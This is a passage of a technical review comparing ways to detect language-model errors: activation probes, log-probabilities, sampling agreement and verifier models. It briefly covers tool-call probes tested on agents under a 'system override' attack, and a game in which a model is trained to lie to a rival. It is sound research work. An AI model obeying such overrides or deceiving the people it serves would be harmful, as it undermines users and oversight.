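The larger models' margins were already centred near zero, so a new threshold hardly helped when the models had to choose between YES and NO. The 8B model did worse in free text because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither word. A user who sees only the text could spot those failures and ask again.

The gap at 8B was only 0.008, but there was little room for improvement. The margin put 2.0% of pairs in the wrong order and the probe 1.1%, so the probe removed a little under half of the margin's mistakes. At 0.6B it removed about two-thirds. The 95% confidence interval for the 8B gap runs from 0.000 to 0.019, so the true reduction could be close to zero or much larger than measured. On the 82 questions that the 4B model answered wrongly, a probe gave the right answer 63% of the time.

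*Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with models' own answers to questions about spelling, using 16 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. For the last letter of a word, the probes' lead in accuracy fell from 0.424 in the smallest models to 0.013 in the largest. But the probes were already right 99% to 100% of the time in the largest models, and a ceiling like this can create a false trend. On a scale that allows for the ceiling, the trend was no longer statistically significant. For two counting tasks, the lead stayed at 0.10 to 0.15 at every model size. As models grow, the gap between activations and answers may therefore close on some tasks and persist on others.

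Villuri and colleagues tested only models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, using artificial questions in English. The strongest commercial models are far more capable and probably don't answer YES to everything on a task this simple. Their margins could still be badly centred on harder questions, but only someone with access to the margins and activations could measure how much information is lost at each step.

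### When the margin misses the signal

Villuri and colleagues give three explanations for uninformative answers, one of which is a misplaced threshold. The AUROCs of the margin and the probe show which of the three applies.

| Cause | Margin | Probe | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The threshold is in the wrong place | high | high | move the threshold or change the prompt |
| The output direction u misses the signal | about 0.5 | high | use the activations |
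| The model has not worked out the answer | low | low | use another source |

The team built a maze task to test whether a probe would indicate a signal where none existed. An ant starts at a known point on a grid and makes a series of moves, and the model must classify a proposed final position as correct or incorrect. Every false position was the true endpoint of another path, so the position alone could not reveal the answer. A probe given only the position scored exactly 0.500.

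Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin scored 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so the model had apparently worked out very little. On paths of two or three moves, the margin scored 0.587 and the probe 0.704. This gap of 0.118 is larger than on the logic task, and a user with only log-probabilities would have missed more than half of the available signal. Log-probabilities therefore recover nearly everything on the logic questions but not on this task.

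The link between a judgement and its answer word can also fail. When the team told models to answer with an arbitrary letter, A or B, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03 with one order of the options, meaning it ranked nearly every pair backwards. Moving the threshold cannot fix this, but a user with a few labelled examples could detect the reversal and undo it.

Other studies have found information in the activations that the output matrix only partly carries into the token probabilities. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) examined models that fail to count items in a prompt. The activations represented the count but were poorly aligned with the output matrix's rows for the digits. Retraining only those rows raised accuracy to between 61% and 100% on four tasks when the model had to reply with a digit. It didn't repair ordinary text generation, and the problem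 did not appear on MMLU or on a standard set of school mathematics problems. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (Park, Pyun and Jo, 2025) found a similar mismatch on multiple-choice questions and reduced it by adjusting the activations as the model ran. An API user can't retrain the output matrix or adjust the activations.

*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) describes a bias towards common words in answers to factual questions. The activations may support the right answer, but a more frequent word of the same type can start with a higher logit and still end up more probable. This could contribute to errors like "BMW" in the Volvo B58 example. A single threshold cannot correct the bias, because its size depends on which words are the candidates. A misplaced threshold also cannot explain the 40% gap that Gekhman and colleagues measured, because they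 compared rankings, which do not depend on a threshold.

### Information outside the two answer words

The margin uses only two logits, but an API that returns log-probabilities often includes more. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) measured how much information remains when fewer logits are visible. They showed three models an image and asked, for example, whether it contained a blue sphere. They then trained probes to identify properties of the image from different parts of the model's output. The table gives the probes' accuracies for Qwen3-VL-8B.

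| What the probe reads | Object's colour | Object's shape | Type of image noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best layer of activations | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| About 500 to 600 logits | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| About 30 to 40 logits | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Only the 20 highest logits for each question | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Logits of "yes" and "no" | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Guessing | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

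A few hundred logits held as much about these properties as the activations did. The 20 highest, the most that OpenAI's option returns, held considerably less, and those of the two answer words held almost nothing. The study did not test whether answers were correct. The logits of the two answer words should hold more about correctness than about colour, because correctness bears directly on the choice between the words, and the logic task suggests that they do. But a user with 20 log-probabilities may learn more from them than from the margin, including things the model was never asked about.

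### When the model writes its own answer

Yes-or-no questions make the loss easy to measure, but most users ask for answers in the model's own words. Villuri and colleagues also had models write the conclusions themselves, and compared probes with ten simple features of the text, such as its length, format and completeness.

| How the team labelled the answers | Ten text features | Probe |
|---|---|---|
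| By matching keywords | 0.870 | 0.856 |
| By two language models, strict standard (4B) | 0.947 | 0.818 |
| By two language models, lenient standard (4B) | 0.970 | 0.837 |

These AUROCs are for patterns of argument outside the training data. The text features did well because the models often failed by writing fragments or half of a conclusion, which is visible in the text. Four measures of the question's difficulty, including its length and number of premises, also beat every probe when the predictions were made before the model had written anything.

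Keyword matching marked 15.7% of the answers as correct, whereas the two language models accepted 5.5% under the strict standard. Keyword labels depend partly on an answer's form, so a probe can predict them by detecting that form, even on new patterns of argument.

This audit shows that a probe's success on free text is weak evidence of hidden information unless someone has also tested what the visible text reveals. The audit does not show that the activations contained nothing more. Strong commercial models rarely give incomplete answers, so the same ten features would probably be much less useful on their errors.

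### The price of recovering probabilities by sampling

A user who sees only text can estimate the margin by repeating a yes-or-no question, but high probabilities are hard to tell apart this way, as with P(True). Suppose a model answers YES with probability 0.999 to one question and 0.99 to another. A user with log-probabilities can tell them apart with one call per question, because NO is ten times as likely for the second. With twenty samples per question, the first returns all YES answers 98% of the time and the second 82% of the time. The two questions tie in about 80% of trials, and the samples rank them correctly in about 18% and wrongly in about 2%.

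If p is the probability of YES, the standard error of a margin estimated from n samples is roughly 1/√(n p(1 − p)), provided n is large. The table shows how many calls it takes to reduce the error to 0.1.

| Probability of YES | Margin | Chance of twenty YES answers in a row | Calls needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 98% | 100,000 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 82% | 10,000 |
| 0.95 | 2.9 | 36% | 2,100 |
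| 0.5 | 0 | ≈ 0 | 400 |

At GPT-6 Astra's price, 100,000 replies of 100 tokens each would cost $500. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) did not estimate how models spread their probability over the numbers from 0 to 100, because this would have taken thousands of requests.

Sampling works better when probabilities vary widely. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) used it to estimate how likely the open model OLMo-7B was to continue passages of its training text with the actual next token. The estimates correlated at 0.71 with the true values after one sample per passage, 0.85 after four and 0.92 after sixteen. Some continuations were nearly certain and others very unlikely, so a few samples were enough to distinguish many of them.

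The logic task falls between these cases. Villuri and colleagues counted only a single answer at a temperature of zero as the model's text, so a user who can sample could do better than their figure of 0.500. A threshold of 2.93 divides the questions about equally, so the small model's probability of YES on a typical question must be near 0.95. At a temperature of 1, it would answer NO about one time in twenty, and more often for invalid conclusions. If the margins for valid and invalid conclusions each follow a bell curve, twenty samples per question would give an AUROC of about 0.7 and a hundred about 0.8, compared with 0.887 for the exact margin. A hidden temperature of 0.5 would remove most of this benefit, because all twenty samples for a typical question would then be YES 94% of the time.

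Raising a logit bias until the answer changes, as in the earlier Canberra example, takes far fewer calls, and *Language Model Inversion* (2023) describes how to do it with a binary search. Each call halves the range that could contain the margin, so eight calls locate a margin between 0 and 20 to within 0.1. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) points out that the number of calls grows only with the logarithm of the precision. However, the search needs a temperature of zero, which GPT-6 Astra's users cannot set.

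A user who sees only text can still change the prompt. Adding worked examples that bring the margins close to zero makes each sample more informative. Measuring a margin to within 0.1 takes about 400 calls when the margin is near zero, compared with about 2,100 at a probability of 0.95. The user would then be measuring the margins under the new prompt, but in the logic task these ranked the conclusions about as well as the original margins did.

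## How much activations add once outputs are fully used

Most studies that favour activations compare a probe with one output-side score at a time, and the probe usually wins. That comparison doesn't show how much a user loses without activations. Signs of a rambling answer to an obscure question appear in the activations, the token probabilities and the text. A probe that detects these signs can have a high AUROC and still add nothing to a predictor that already uses the outputs well.

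A better measure is the conditional gain, the rise in AUROC when activations join such a predictor:

Δ = AUROC(S + H) − AUROC(S)

Here S is the output-side information and H is the activations. The gain from adding H depends on how good each one is and how much they overlap. Suppose a score from the outputs has an AUROC of 0.85 and a probe on the activations has an AUROC of 0.80. Suppose also that both scores follow bell curves of equal width and that we combine them with the best weighted sum. The table shows how the combined AUROC changes with the correlation between the two scores, measured separately among right answers and among wrong answers.

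| Correlation | AUROC of both together | Conditional gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.909 | 0.059 |
| 0.5 | 0.865 | 0.015 |
| 0.8 | 0.850 | 0.000 |

The probe is equally good in all three rows, but in the last one it is useless to anyone who has the output score.

### A direct measurement

In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) measured how much activations add beyond outputs, using Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For Qwen, they chose the main analysis before looking at which answers were right.

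Both tasks come from cybersecurity, which has standard catalogues to check answers against. In the recall task, the model reads the name and description of an attack technique or a software weakness and writes its catalogue identifier, such as CWE-79. A response counts as wrong if it contains an identifier that doesn't exist. A real identifier for a different weakness counts as right, so the task tests only for invented identifiers. The other task has about 1,750 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Qwen got 8% of the recall responses and 18% of the multiple-choice questions wrong, while Llama got 4% and 19% wrong.

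The researchers sorted the output-side information into five blocks. The table gives the AUROC of each block on its own for Qwen.

| Block | Recall task | AUROC | Multiple choice | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | identifiers in the response | 0.983 | letter chosen | 0.488 |
| Form | length, layout, number of identifiers | 0.666 | option lengths, shared words | 0.533 |
| Text | full response | 0.929 | text of the chosen option | 0.530 |
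| Generation | token probabilities, agreement between samples, stated confidence | 0.802 | token probabilities, agreement between samples | 0.826 |
| Prompt | prompt text and type of task | 0.646 | question and all options | 0.578 |

They combined the blocks by a method called stacking.

1. Fit a logistic regression to each block, so that every answer gets five scores.
2. Fit a second logistic regression that combines the five scores. To avoid overfitting, use scores from regressions fitted without the answer in question.
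3. Fit a probe to the activations at a layer 70% of the way through the model, at the tokens of the identifier or the answer letter.
4. Fit the second regression again with the probe's score as a sixth input, and compare the two versions on test answers.

The two versions use the same five output-side scores, so any difference in AUROC comes from adding the probe.

| Model and task | Outputs | Activations | Both | Gain | 95% interval |
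|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, recall | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 | 0.0006 to 0.0028 |
| Llama, recall | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 | 0.0014 to 0.0075 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 | 0.0189 to 0.0389 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 | 0.0447 to 0.0751 |
| Llama, multiple choice, with the full response | 0.7689 | 0.7916 | 0.8075 | 0.0387 | 0.0264 to 0.0515 |

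The activations added something every time, but they added least on recall, where the probe's own score was highest. The last row shows how an incomplete baseline inflates the gain. The original text block contained only the chosen option. That left out little for Qwen, which usually replied with a single letter, but it left out Llama's explanations, which had a median length of 886 characters. When the rest of the reply was included, Llama's gain fell by about a third, while Qwen's hardly changed, at 0.0277.

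### How to read the small gain on recall

Qwen's baseline on recall was so high that even a perfect predictor could have added only 0.0111, so its gain of 0.0016 is hard to compare directly with 0.0387. A fairer comparison is the percentage by which activations reduced the number of pairs of right and wrong answers put in the wrong order. This reduction was similar on the two tasks. On recall, it was about 14% for both models. On multiple choice, with the full response in the baseline, it was 16% for Qwen and 17% for Llama.

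The recall baseline is so high because the identifier alone gives an AUROC of 0.983. The same identifiers recur in answers to different prompts, so a classifier can learn from the training answers that a particular identifier is invented. This would not help a user whose model invents new identifiers. Li and colleagues also ran a version of the test for Qwen that divided the identifiers into five groups and tested on a group left out of training. This version redefined the labels and activations to cover only the identifiers in each group, so the task is not quite the same. The baseline AUROC fell to 0.809, and adding activations raised it to 0.838. The gain of 0.0285 is almost the same as Qwen's gain on multiple choice, and it again removes about 15% of the mistakes.

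Better probes did not change the result on recall. In one variant, the researchers turned each identifier into a statement that it exists in the catalogue and read the activations for that statement. The AUROC of the activations alone rose from 0.944 to 0.978, but the conditional gain rose only to 0.0043. On multiple choice, the type of probe mattered more. Replacing the logistic regression with a small neural network cut Qwen's gain from 0.0289 to 0.0045.

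These estimates of the gain could be too low or too high. The probe used one layer, chosen in advance, and a better-chosen layer might add more. But the baseline represented text by counts of words and letter sequences, and it included neither semantic entropy nor a verifier model (a second language model that judges the answer). A stronger baseline might leave less for activations to add. Qwen's multiple-choice baseline also scored slightly lower than its generation block alone (0.820 against 0.826), so about 0.006 of the 0.0289 gain only makes up for imperfect stacking.

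### What a text-only user would lose

The generation block contains token probabilities, which a text-only API does not return. When Li and colleagues removed the whole block, the baseline AUROC on multiple-choice questions fell to 0.568 for Qwen and 0.560 for Llama, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Adding activations then raised it by 0.257 and 0.222, respectively. On recall, where the identifier provides most of the information, removing the block increased the gain from activations only to 0.0038 for Qwen and 0.0057 for Llama.

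A text-only user has no token probabilities but can still sample repeatedly, so neither baseline describes them. On Qwen's multiple-choice questions, all the information together gave 0.849. A text-only user with the same kinds of signal would get between 0.568 (if agreement between samples were uninformative) and about 0.820 (if it were as good as the probabilities). The loss from having only text is therefore between 0.03 and 0.28. Li and colleagues did not separate sample agreement from token probabilities, so their data cannot narrow this range.

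Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy worked about as well when computed from counts of sampled answers as from the model's probabilities, which suggests a loss near the lower end. But their questions had free-form answers. The loss may be larger when the answer is a single letter, because single letters tend to vary less between samples and a handful of samples is too few to distinguish one high probability from another.

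### Question difficulty and visible reasoning

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, measured what activations add while a model is still reasoning. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its 48 layers four times for every token. It worked on logic puzzles, deciding from given facts and rules whether a statement was true, false or unknown. Kirin first tested the activations just before the final-answer line, but 56% of the responses in one set had already stated the correct conclusion by then, so a probe could have been checking a finished answer. Later tests therefore used only the first 48 tokens of reasoning, from responses that had not yet stated an answer.

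| Baseline | Baseline alone | With activations | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of the 48 tokens | 0.530 | 0.683 | 0.153 |
| The same, plus six features of the question | 0.681 | 0.734 | 0.053 |

Adding features such as prompt length and the number of steps in the proof cut the gain by about two-thirds, so much of what the probe detected was question difficulty. With only 59 wrong answers in the test, the 95% interval for the remaining gain runs from −0.006 to 0.109.

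The probe captures more than question difficulty. Kirin also compared right and wrong answers to the same question, so difficulty was the same for both. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs, against 52% for the baseline. But a simple classifier using only the words in the same 48 tokens did equally well, at 75%, so the text contained information that log-probabilities and question features had missed. When several complete answers to a question were available, adding the early probe to a baseline that included their agreement did not measurably improve decisions about when to abstain.

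Models also differ in how much their activations add to features of the question. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) trained probes on activations from just before the first word of the answer and compared them with the best of several classifiers that used only the question. On PopQA, the probe was 4.4 percentage points more accurate at predicting correctness for Qwen3-1.7B, 5.8 for Qwen3-4B and 24.9 for Llama 3.2 3B. Size can't explain Llama's larger gain, since its 3 billion parameters put it between the two Qwen models. Kazei suggests that the difference comes from training. Meta trained Llama 3 to refuse questions that it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly, and the reports on Qwen3 describe no such step.

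The baseline had no token probabilities, samples or answer text, so these figures don't measure how much activations add once outputs are fully used. They do show that a result for one family of models may not hold for another, which is a reason for caution in generalizing from the two models that Li and colleagues tested, and in applying results to commercial models whose training is secret.

### Benchmarks that supply the answers

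Other studies report a much larger advantage for activations. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) compared probes with sampling on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the three models. FEVER contains claims to check against Wikipedia, and the synthetic set contains simple facts such as capital cities.

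| Test set | Best probe | Three sampling scores |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval-QA | 0.998 | 0.44–0.53 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.91–0.93 | 0.43–0.54 |
| FEVER | 0.93–0.96 | 0.43–0.53 |
| Synthetic facts | 0.999–1.000 | 0.49–0.53 |

The linear probes alone reached at least 0.997 on HaluEval-QA. These results don't show that a text-only user loses almost everything, because the probes used the answers being judged and the sampling methods did not. Each benchmark supplied a right and a wrong answer to the same prompt instead of having the model write one. The probe read the activations that the model computed for the supplied answer, while the sampling methods drew new answers from the prompt alone and measured how much they varied.

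Sampling cannot succeed on such a test because the score it produces depends only on the question. The right and wrong answers to each question get the same score, so even a perfect measure of the model's uncertainty would have an AUROC of 0.5. Random variation between samples can explain the small departures from 0.5 in the table. Aiersilan also attributes the weak results to this mismatch between the score and the test, not to a flaw in sampling.

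The mismatch explains the low scores for sampling but not the high scores for probes, which could come from how the benchmark's answers were made. ChatGPT deliberately wrote false answers for HaluEval, and these may differ from correct answers in style, likely including length. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that length alone often matched or beat more elaborate detectors, and that wrong answers were longer in HaluEval too. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) reports that false answers averaged 76.5 words and true ones 35.0 in a set of 15,443 pairs of answers about financial documents.

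One of Aiersilan's own results fits this explanation. On HaluEval-QA, a measure of how widely attention spreads in the model's first layer had an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.94. The first layer has done very little processing, so the measure probably reflects surface features of the text. Aiersilan attributes the result to attention concentrating on the relevant words when the supplied passage supports the answer.

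Style cannot explain the results on the synthetic set, where the two answers differ in a single word, such as "Paris" or "Berlin". However, that set draws on only 78 facts. One true and one false item per fact would give 156 different items, but the test used 400, so many items probably appeared in both the training and test data.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, tested the effect of supplied answers more directly. Their probe, which measures how activations change between layers of Llama 3.3 70B, had an AUROC of 0.96 on HaluEval's supplied answers but 0.62 on answers the model generated. Their text-only control scored 0.98.

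The control is weaker evidence than it appears, partly because it measures how similar a false answer is to the reference answer, which a user would not have. The paper that reports it also describes prompts that contain both the right and the wrong answer, whereas Aiersilan's prompts contained only one answer. Three of the paper's tables give different AUROCs for the same probe on HaluEval (0.96, 0.91 and 0.64). A standard probe of the kind that Aiersilan used reached only 0.54. The fall from 0.96 to 0.62 is therefore a sign of a serious problem with HaluEval, but not a reliable estimate of its size.

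Benchmark flaws do not explain every good result for probes. On HaluBench, where Hussain and Kantarcioglu say the prompt contains no answer, two kinds of trained probe scored 0.91 for Llama 3.3 70B and averaged 0.88 over twelve models. For the same Llama model, SelfCheckGPT scored 0.54 and P(True) scored 0.60. The text control scored 0.77, so the wording may account for part of the probes' success. On RAGTruth, a set of answers based on retrieved documents, the same two probes did no better than guessing.

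Results on HaluEval vary widely between studies. *MultiHaluDet* (2026) reports 0.984 and 0.986 for a detector that uses activations. *OpenHalDet* (2026), by contrast, reports that stated confidence scored higher for Qwen3-8B (0.67) than two activation-based detectors (0.59 and 0.58). Across all of that study's datasets, however, one of those detectors averaged 0.69 and stated confidence averaged 0.60. A high HaluEval score is therefore poor evidence of how much a user without access to activations would lose on answers that a model wrote itself.

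### Errors in tool calls

Many models now act as agents that call tools, for example to search a mailbox or make a payment. In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) tested whether a probe can recognise a wrong call. They ran three models on banking, travel, Slack and office tasks, normally and under three kinds of attack. They counted a call as wrong if its tool, arguments or order did not match the benchmark's reference.

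They trained the probe only on normal runs and compared it with three simpler scores. Two came from the probabilities of the tokens in the call. A text-only user could compute the third, which measured agreement between four versions of the call. The table gives AUROCs for normal runs and for "system override", the attack under which the probes did worst.

| Model and condition | Probe | Token entropy | Disagreement between calls |
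|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V-Flash, normal | 0.699 | 0.718 | 0.650 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash, system override | 0.621 | 0.711 | 0.742 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, normal | 0.621 | 0.799 | 0.704 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, system override | 0.575 | 0.782 | 0.645 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, normal | 0.695 | 0.736 | 0.677 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, system override | 0.431 | 0.758 | 0.730 |

Both token-probability scores beat the probe in all twelve combinations of model and condition, and disagreement between calls beat it in eight. After correcting for multiple comparisons, only the differences for Qwen2.5-14B under system override were statistically significant. The probe did worse than guessing in that case, while all three simple scores stayed above 0.7.

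The output scores had one advantage in this comparison, because they used the call itself, while the probe used the last layer's activations from before the model wrote the call. Bhandari and Lingthep also did not combine the probe with the output scores, so their study doesn't measure how much the probe would add to them. Even a weak probe can add something if its mistakes differ from those of the other scores. The study shows that a probe can fail when conditions change, much as Orgad and colleagues' probes often did on new tasks.

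A probe can fall below chance if it has learned something that matched the intended label only in training. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrated this with a game in which a model should tell an ally a secret bit (0 or 1) and tell a rival the opposite. In rounds with an ally, the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so the training data cannot show which one the probe has learned. In rounds with a rival they are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for the true bit and its AUROC for the required answer always add up to 1.

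For a model trained to play this game, a probe trained only on ally rounds had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit in rival rounds. A probe trained on both kinds of round reached 1.000 on the same activations, so they did contain the information, though this probe also had about twice as many training examples. Bhandari and Lingthep's data do not show whether the same thing happened under system override, but it could have, because they trained only on normal runs.

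### What a fair comparison needs

In a fair comparison, the tested model would, among other things, write the answers, and every method would score the same ones.

- **A strong text baseline.** The baseline should include the question, the full response, repeated samples, stated confidence and a verifier model. It should also include simple features such as length, since ten of them beat a probe in some of Villuri and colleagues' tests on free text.
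- **Another model's activations.** A text-only user can run an open model on the finished answer, as Rathmayr and colleagues did, so only what the writing model's activations add beyond this counts as a loss.
- **Controls for difficulty and length.** Comparing answers to the same question removes differences in difficulty. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) controlled for length by matching right and wrong answers until length alone had an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.53.
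- **Separate training and test data.** All answers to a question should be in the same part of the data, and so should recurring facts or identifiers. Kirin found that related examples on both sides of the split had inflated results in an earlier paper.
- **Enough errors.** Li and colleagues had 318 wrong answers from Qwen on multiple choice, and their 95% interval was 0.02 wide. Kirin's 59 wrong answers gave an interval more than five times as wide, too wide to detect a gain of 0.03.

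The comparison should also report each level of access separately. With T for everything a text-only user can obtain, P for token probabilities and H for the writing model's activations, the total loss from text-only access is

AUROC(T + P + H) − AUROC(T) = [AUROC(T + P) − AUROC(T)] + [AUROC(T + P + H) − AUROC(T + P)]

The first bracket is the loss from hiding the probabilities, and the second is the further loss from hiding the activations. Li and colleagues estimated the second loss for two small models, using a simpler version of T. For a closed commercial model, only the provider can measure this second loss.

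## Errors the model repeats with confidence

In *SAC3*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) asked a language model "Is 3691 a prime number?" It answered no and explained that 3691 is divisible by 7 and 13, but 3691 is prime. The model answered no every time they repeated the question, so the entropy of its yes-or-no answers is zero, the same as for a model that is always right. Only the explanation changed, with one sample giving the factors as 7 and 19.

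Two other checks did reveal the error. The same model answered yes to the reworded question "Is the number 3691 prime?", and a second model answered yes to the original wording. Both checks need only text. Their usefulness depends on how often models repeat a wrong answer, and on whether rewording the question changes that answer or other models make the same error.

### How common repeated errors are

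Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if the model gives a wrong answer with the same meaning every time it answers the question. They generated one answer at temperature 0 and 15 more at temperature 0.5, and counted a self-consistent error if the first answer was wrong and an entailment model classified all 16 as equivalent.

They applied this test to nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia and science questions. Errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models grew. The number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so they made up a larger share of the remaining errors. The largest of these models are far weaker than today's commercial ones, and the trend may not continue.

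The low temperature makes the count higher than it would be at a temperature of 1. If a model chooses between two answers and gives the wrong one 90% of the time at a temperature of 1, the chance that all fifteen samples repeat the error is 21% at that temperature and 83% at 0.5. Some of the errors that Tan and colleagues counted would therefore not appear in every sample at a higher temperature.

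Confident errors cannot be too common in a model with a low average loss. If a model gives a wrong answer with a probability of 0.99, it leaves at most 0.01 for the right one, so its loss on that question is at least −ln 0.01, or 4.6 nats. A model with an average loss of 0.5 nats can therefore make such an error on at most 11% of questions. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, proved a general version of this bound for questions with one right answer. The bound helps explain why agreement between samples usually indicates a correct answer. But training that rewards a model for its best guess does not minimise this loss, so the bound may allow many more confident errors in a commercial model.

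A model sometimes gives a confident wrong answer to a question it can answer correctly. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) looked for such errors.

1. Keep only questions that the model answers correctly once at a temperature of zero and five times at 0.5.
2. Ask each question again after an irrelevant introduction. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In another, a student called Bob is taking a test that he only needs to pass.
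3. Collect the new wrong answers and measure the model's certainty by the probability of the first token, its lead over the second most likely token, or semantic entropy.

The researchers set each certainty threshold where it best separated right answers from wrong ones, and between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were still above it. Gemma 2 27B was as certain of its errors as the 9B version, or slightly more so. Instruction tuning made the problem worse. With the child's introduction, about 20% of errors had a probability of at least 0.5 in the base Mistral model and at least 0.9 in the instruction-tuned version.

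The model repeated confident errors across the two introductions more often than chance would predict. When the instruction-tuned Mistral answered trivia questions, 36% of the confident errors it made under either introduction appeared under both. Random selections of the same size from its errors overlapped by 8%.

A user could catch many errors of this kind by asking the question again without the introduction, since the model had answered it correctly that way six times. Rewording is less likely to help if the model has stored a wrong fact. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) describes high-confidence errors that persist even when the model receives evidence against them. Simhi and colleagues excluded questions that the model could not answer, so their percentages do not measure how common stored errors are.

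### The most that agreement can reveal

A better formula for measuring agreement would not solve the problem. All such formulas summarise the 10 × 10 table described earlier, which shows how strongly each sampled answer implies each of the others. Xue and colleagues estimated how well any such formula could work by training a graph neural network to find the best function of this table. The network treats each answer as a point and each table entry as the strength of a link between two points, and it learns from labelled examples which patterns accompany wrong answers.

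The network was tested on new data from Llama 2 13B, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, with two sets of questions. In all six combinations of model and question set, the best existing score had an AUROC close to the network's. The best score varied between combinations, so a user would need labelled questions to choose it. The network's result is only an estimate of the ceiling, because a better network or more training data might find patterns that this one missed.

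If ten answers all have the same meaning, every entry in the table is close to 1 whether the answers are right or wrong. Any score computed from the table alone is therefore nearly the same for a repeated error as for a repeated correct answer. To tell them apart, a user needs other evidence, such as the content of the answers, the model's stated confidence or another model's answers.

### Checking against a second model

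Xue and colleagues added a verifier model, which answers the same question ten times. A second 10 × 10 table then records how strongly each of the first model's answers implies each of the verifier's. They computed the mean pairwise distance for both tables and combined the results:

D = (1 − λ) · D_self + λ · D_cross

Here λ, a number between 0 and 1 chosen on labelled questions, sets the verifier's weight. If the verifier always answered correctly, 1 − D_cross would estimate the share of the first model's answers that are correct.

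One of their example questions is who originally sang "Fool (If You Think It's Over)". The correct answer is Chris Rea. Llama 3 70B answered Elkie Brooks nine times and Chris Rea once, while Mixtral answered Chris Rea all ten times. The table compares this case with three simplified ones, in which every entry is zero or one.

| First model's answers | Verifier's answers | D_self | D_cross | D at λ = 0.5 |
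|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine wrong, one right (the song) | All right | 0.183 | 0.922 | 0.55 |
| All right | All right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All the same wrong answer | The same wrong answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All right | All wrong | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

Comparing the first model's answers with the verifier's reveals the error about the song, which is barely detectable from the first model's answers alone. The comparison cannot reveal an error that both models make, and it gives a false alarm when only the verifier is wrong.

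The estimated ceiling rose when the network could use both tables, even when the verifiers were weaker than the model they checked. A simple weighted average came close to the new ceiling. A weak verifier can help because it gets different questions wrong. In tests by Tan and colleagues, when Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Models with more similar training might share more errors.

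Even if a verifier shares few of the model's errors, how useful its warnings are depends on its accuracy. Suppose a model repeats its answer every time on 1,000 questions and is wrong on 50 of them. A verifier that repeats one in ten of those errors disagrees with the model on the other 45. If the verifier is also wrong on 30% of the 950 questions the model got right, it raises 285 false alarms, and only 14% of its warnings identify actual errors. If it is wrong on 5% of those questions, nearly half do.

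To save computation, Xue and colleagues call the verifier only for some questions.

1. Sample ten answers from the first model and compute D_self.
2. If D_self is below a low threshold, accept the answer. If it is above a high threshold, flag it.
3. If D_self is between the two, sample ten answers from the verifier and flag the answer if D_cross is above a third threshold.

With Llama 3 70B as the verifier, the largest gain in AUROC averaged 0.10 on two sets of questions and 0.07 on a third. Calling the verifier on 40% to 49% of the questions achieved 70% of this gain, and calling it on 72% to 87% achieved 95%.

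This procedure is poorly suited to catching confident errors. An answer that never varies has a D_self near zero, so the second step accepts it without checking it with the verifier, and the 3691 error would pass. A user could instead send the most consistent answers to the verifier, since the others already look doubtful. This adds little cost when the verifier is much cheaper than the model it checks, as GPT-6 Luna is compared with GPT-6 Astra. But both are OpenAI models and may share errors that another company's model would not make.

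SAC3 combines the second model with rewording. A language model writes several versions of the question and checks that they mean the same thing. Both models then answer them, and the method compares each new question and answer with the original pair. Comparing answers alone wouldn't work, because "no" to "Is 3691 prime?" means the same as "yes" to "Does 3691 have factors other than 1 and itself?" Each comparison scores 0 if the pairs agree and 1 if they conflict. The final score adds the averages for the first model on reworded questions, the second model on the original and the second model on reworded questions. For 3691, all three averages are 1, compared with 0 when the first model repeatedly answers the original question.

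On two sets of open-ended questions, SAC3 had AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.77, compared with 0.74 and 0.71 for repetition alone. It reached at least 0.97 on two sets of yes-or-no questions, including one about primes. Those results are weaker evidence about repeated errors, because the researchers wrote the wrong answers about primes instead of collecting the model's own.

### Whether activations catch repeated errors

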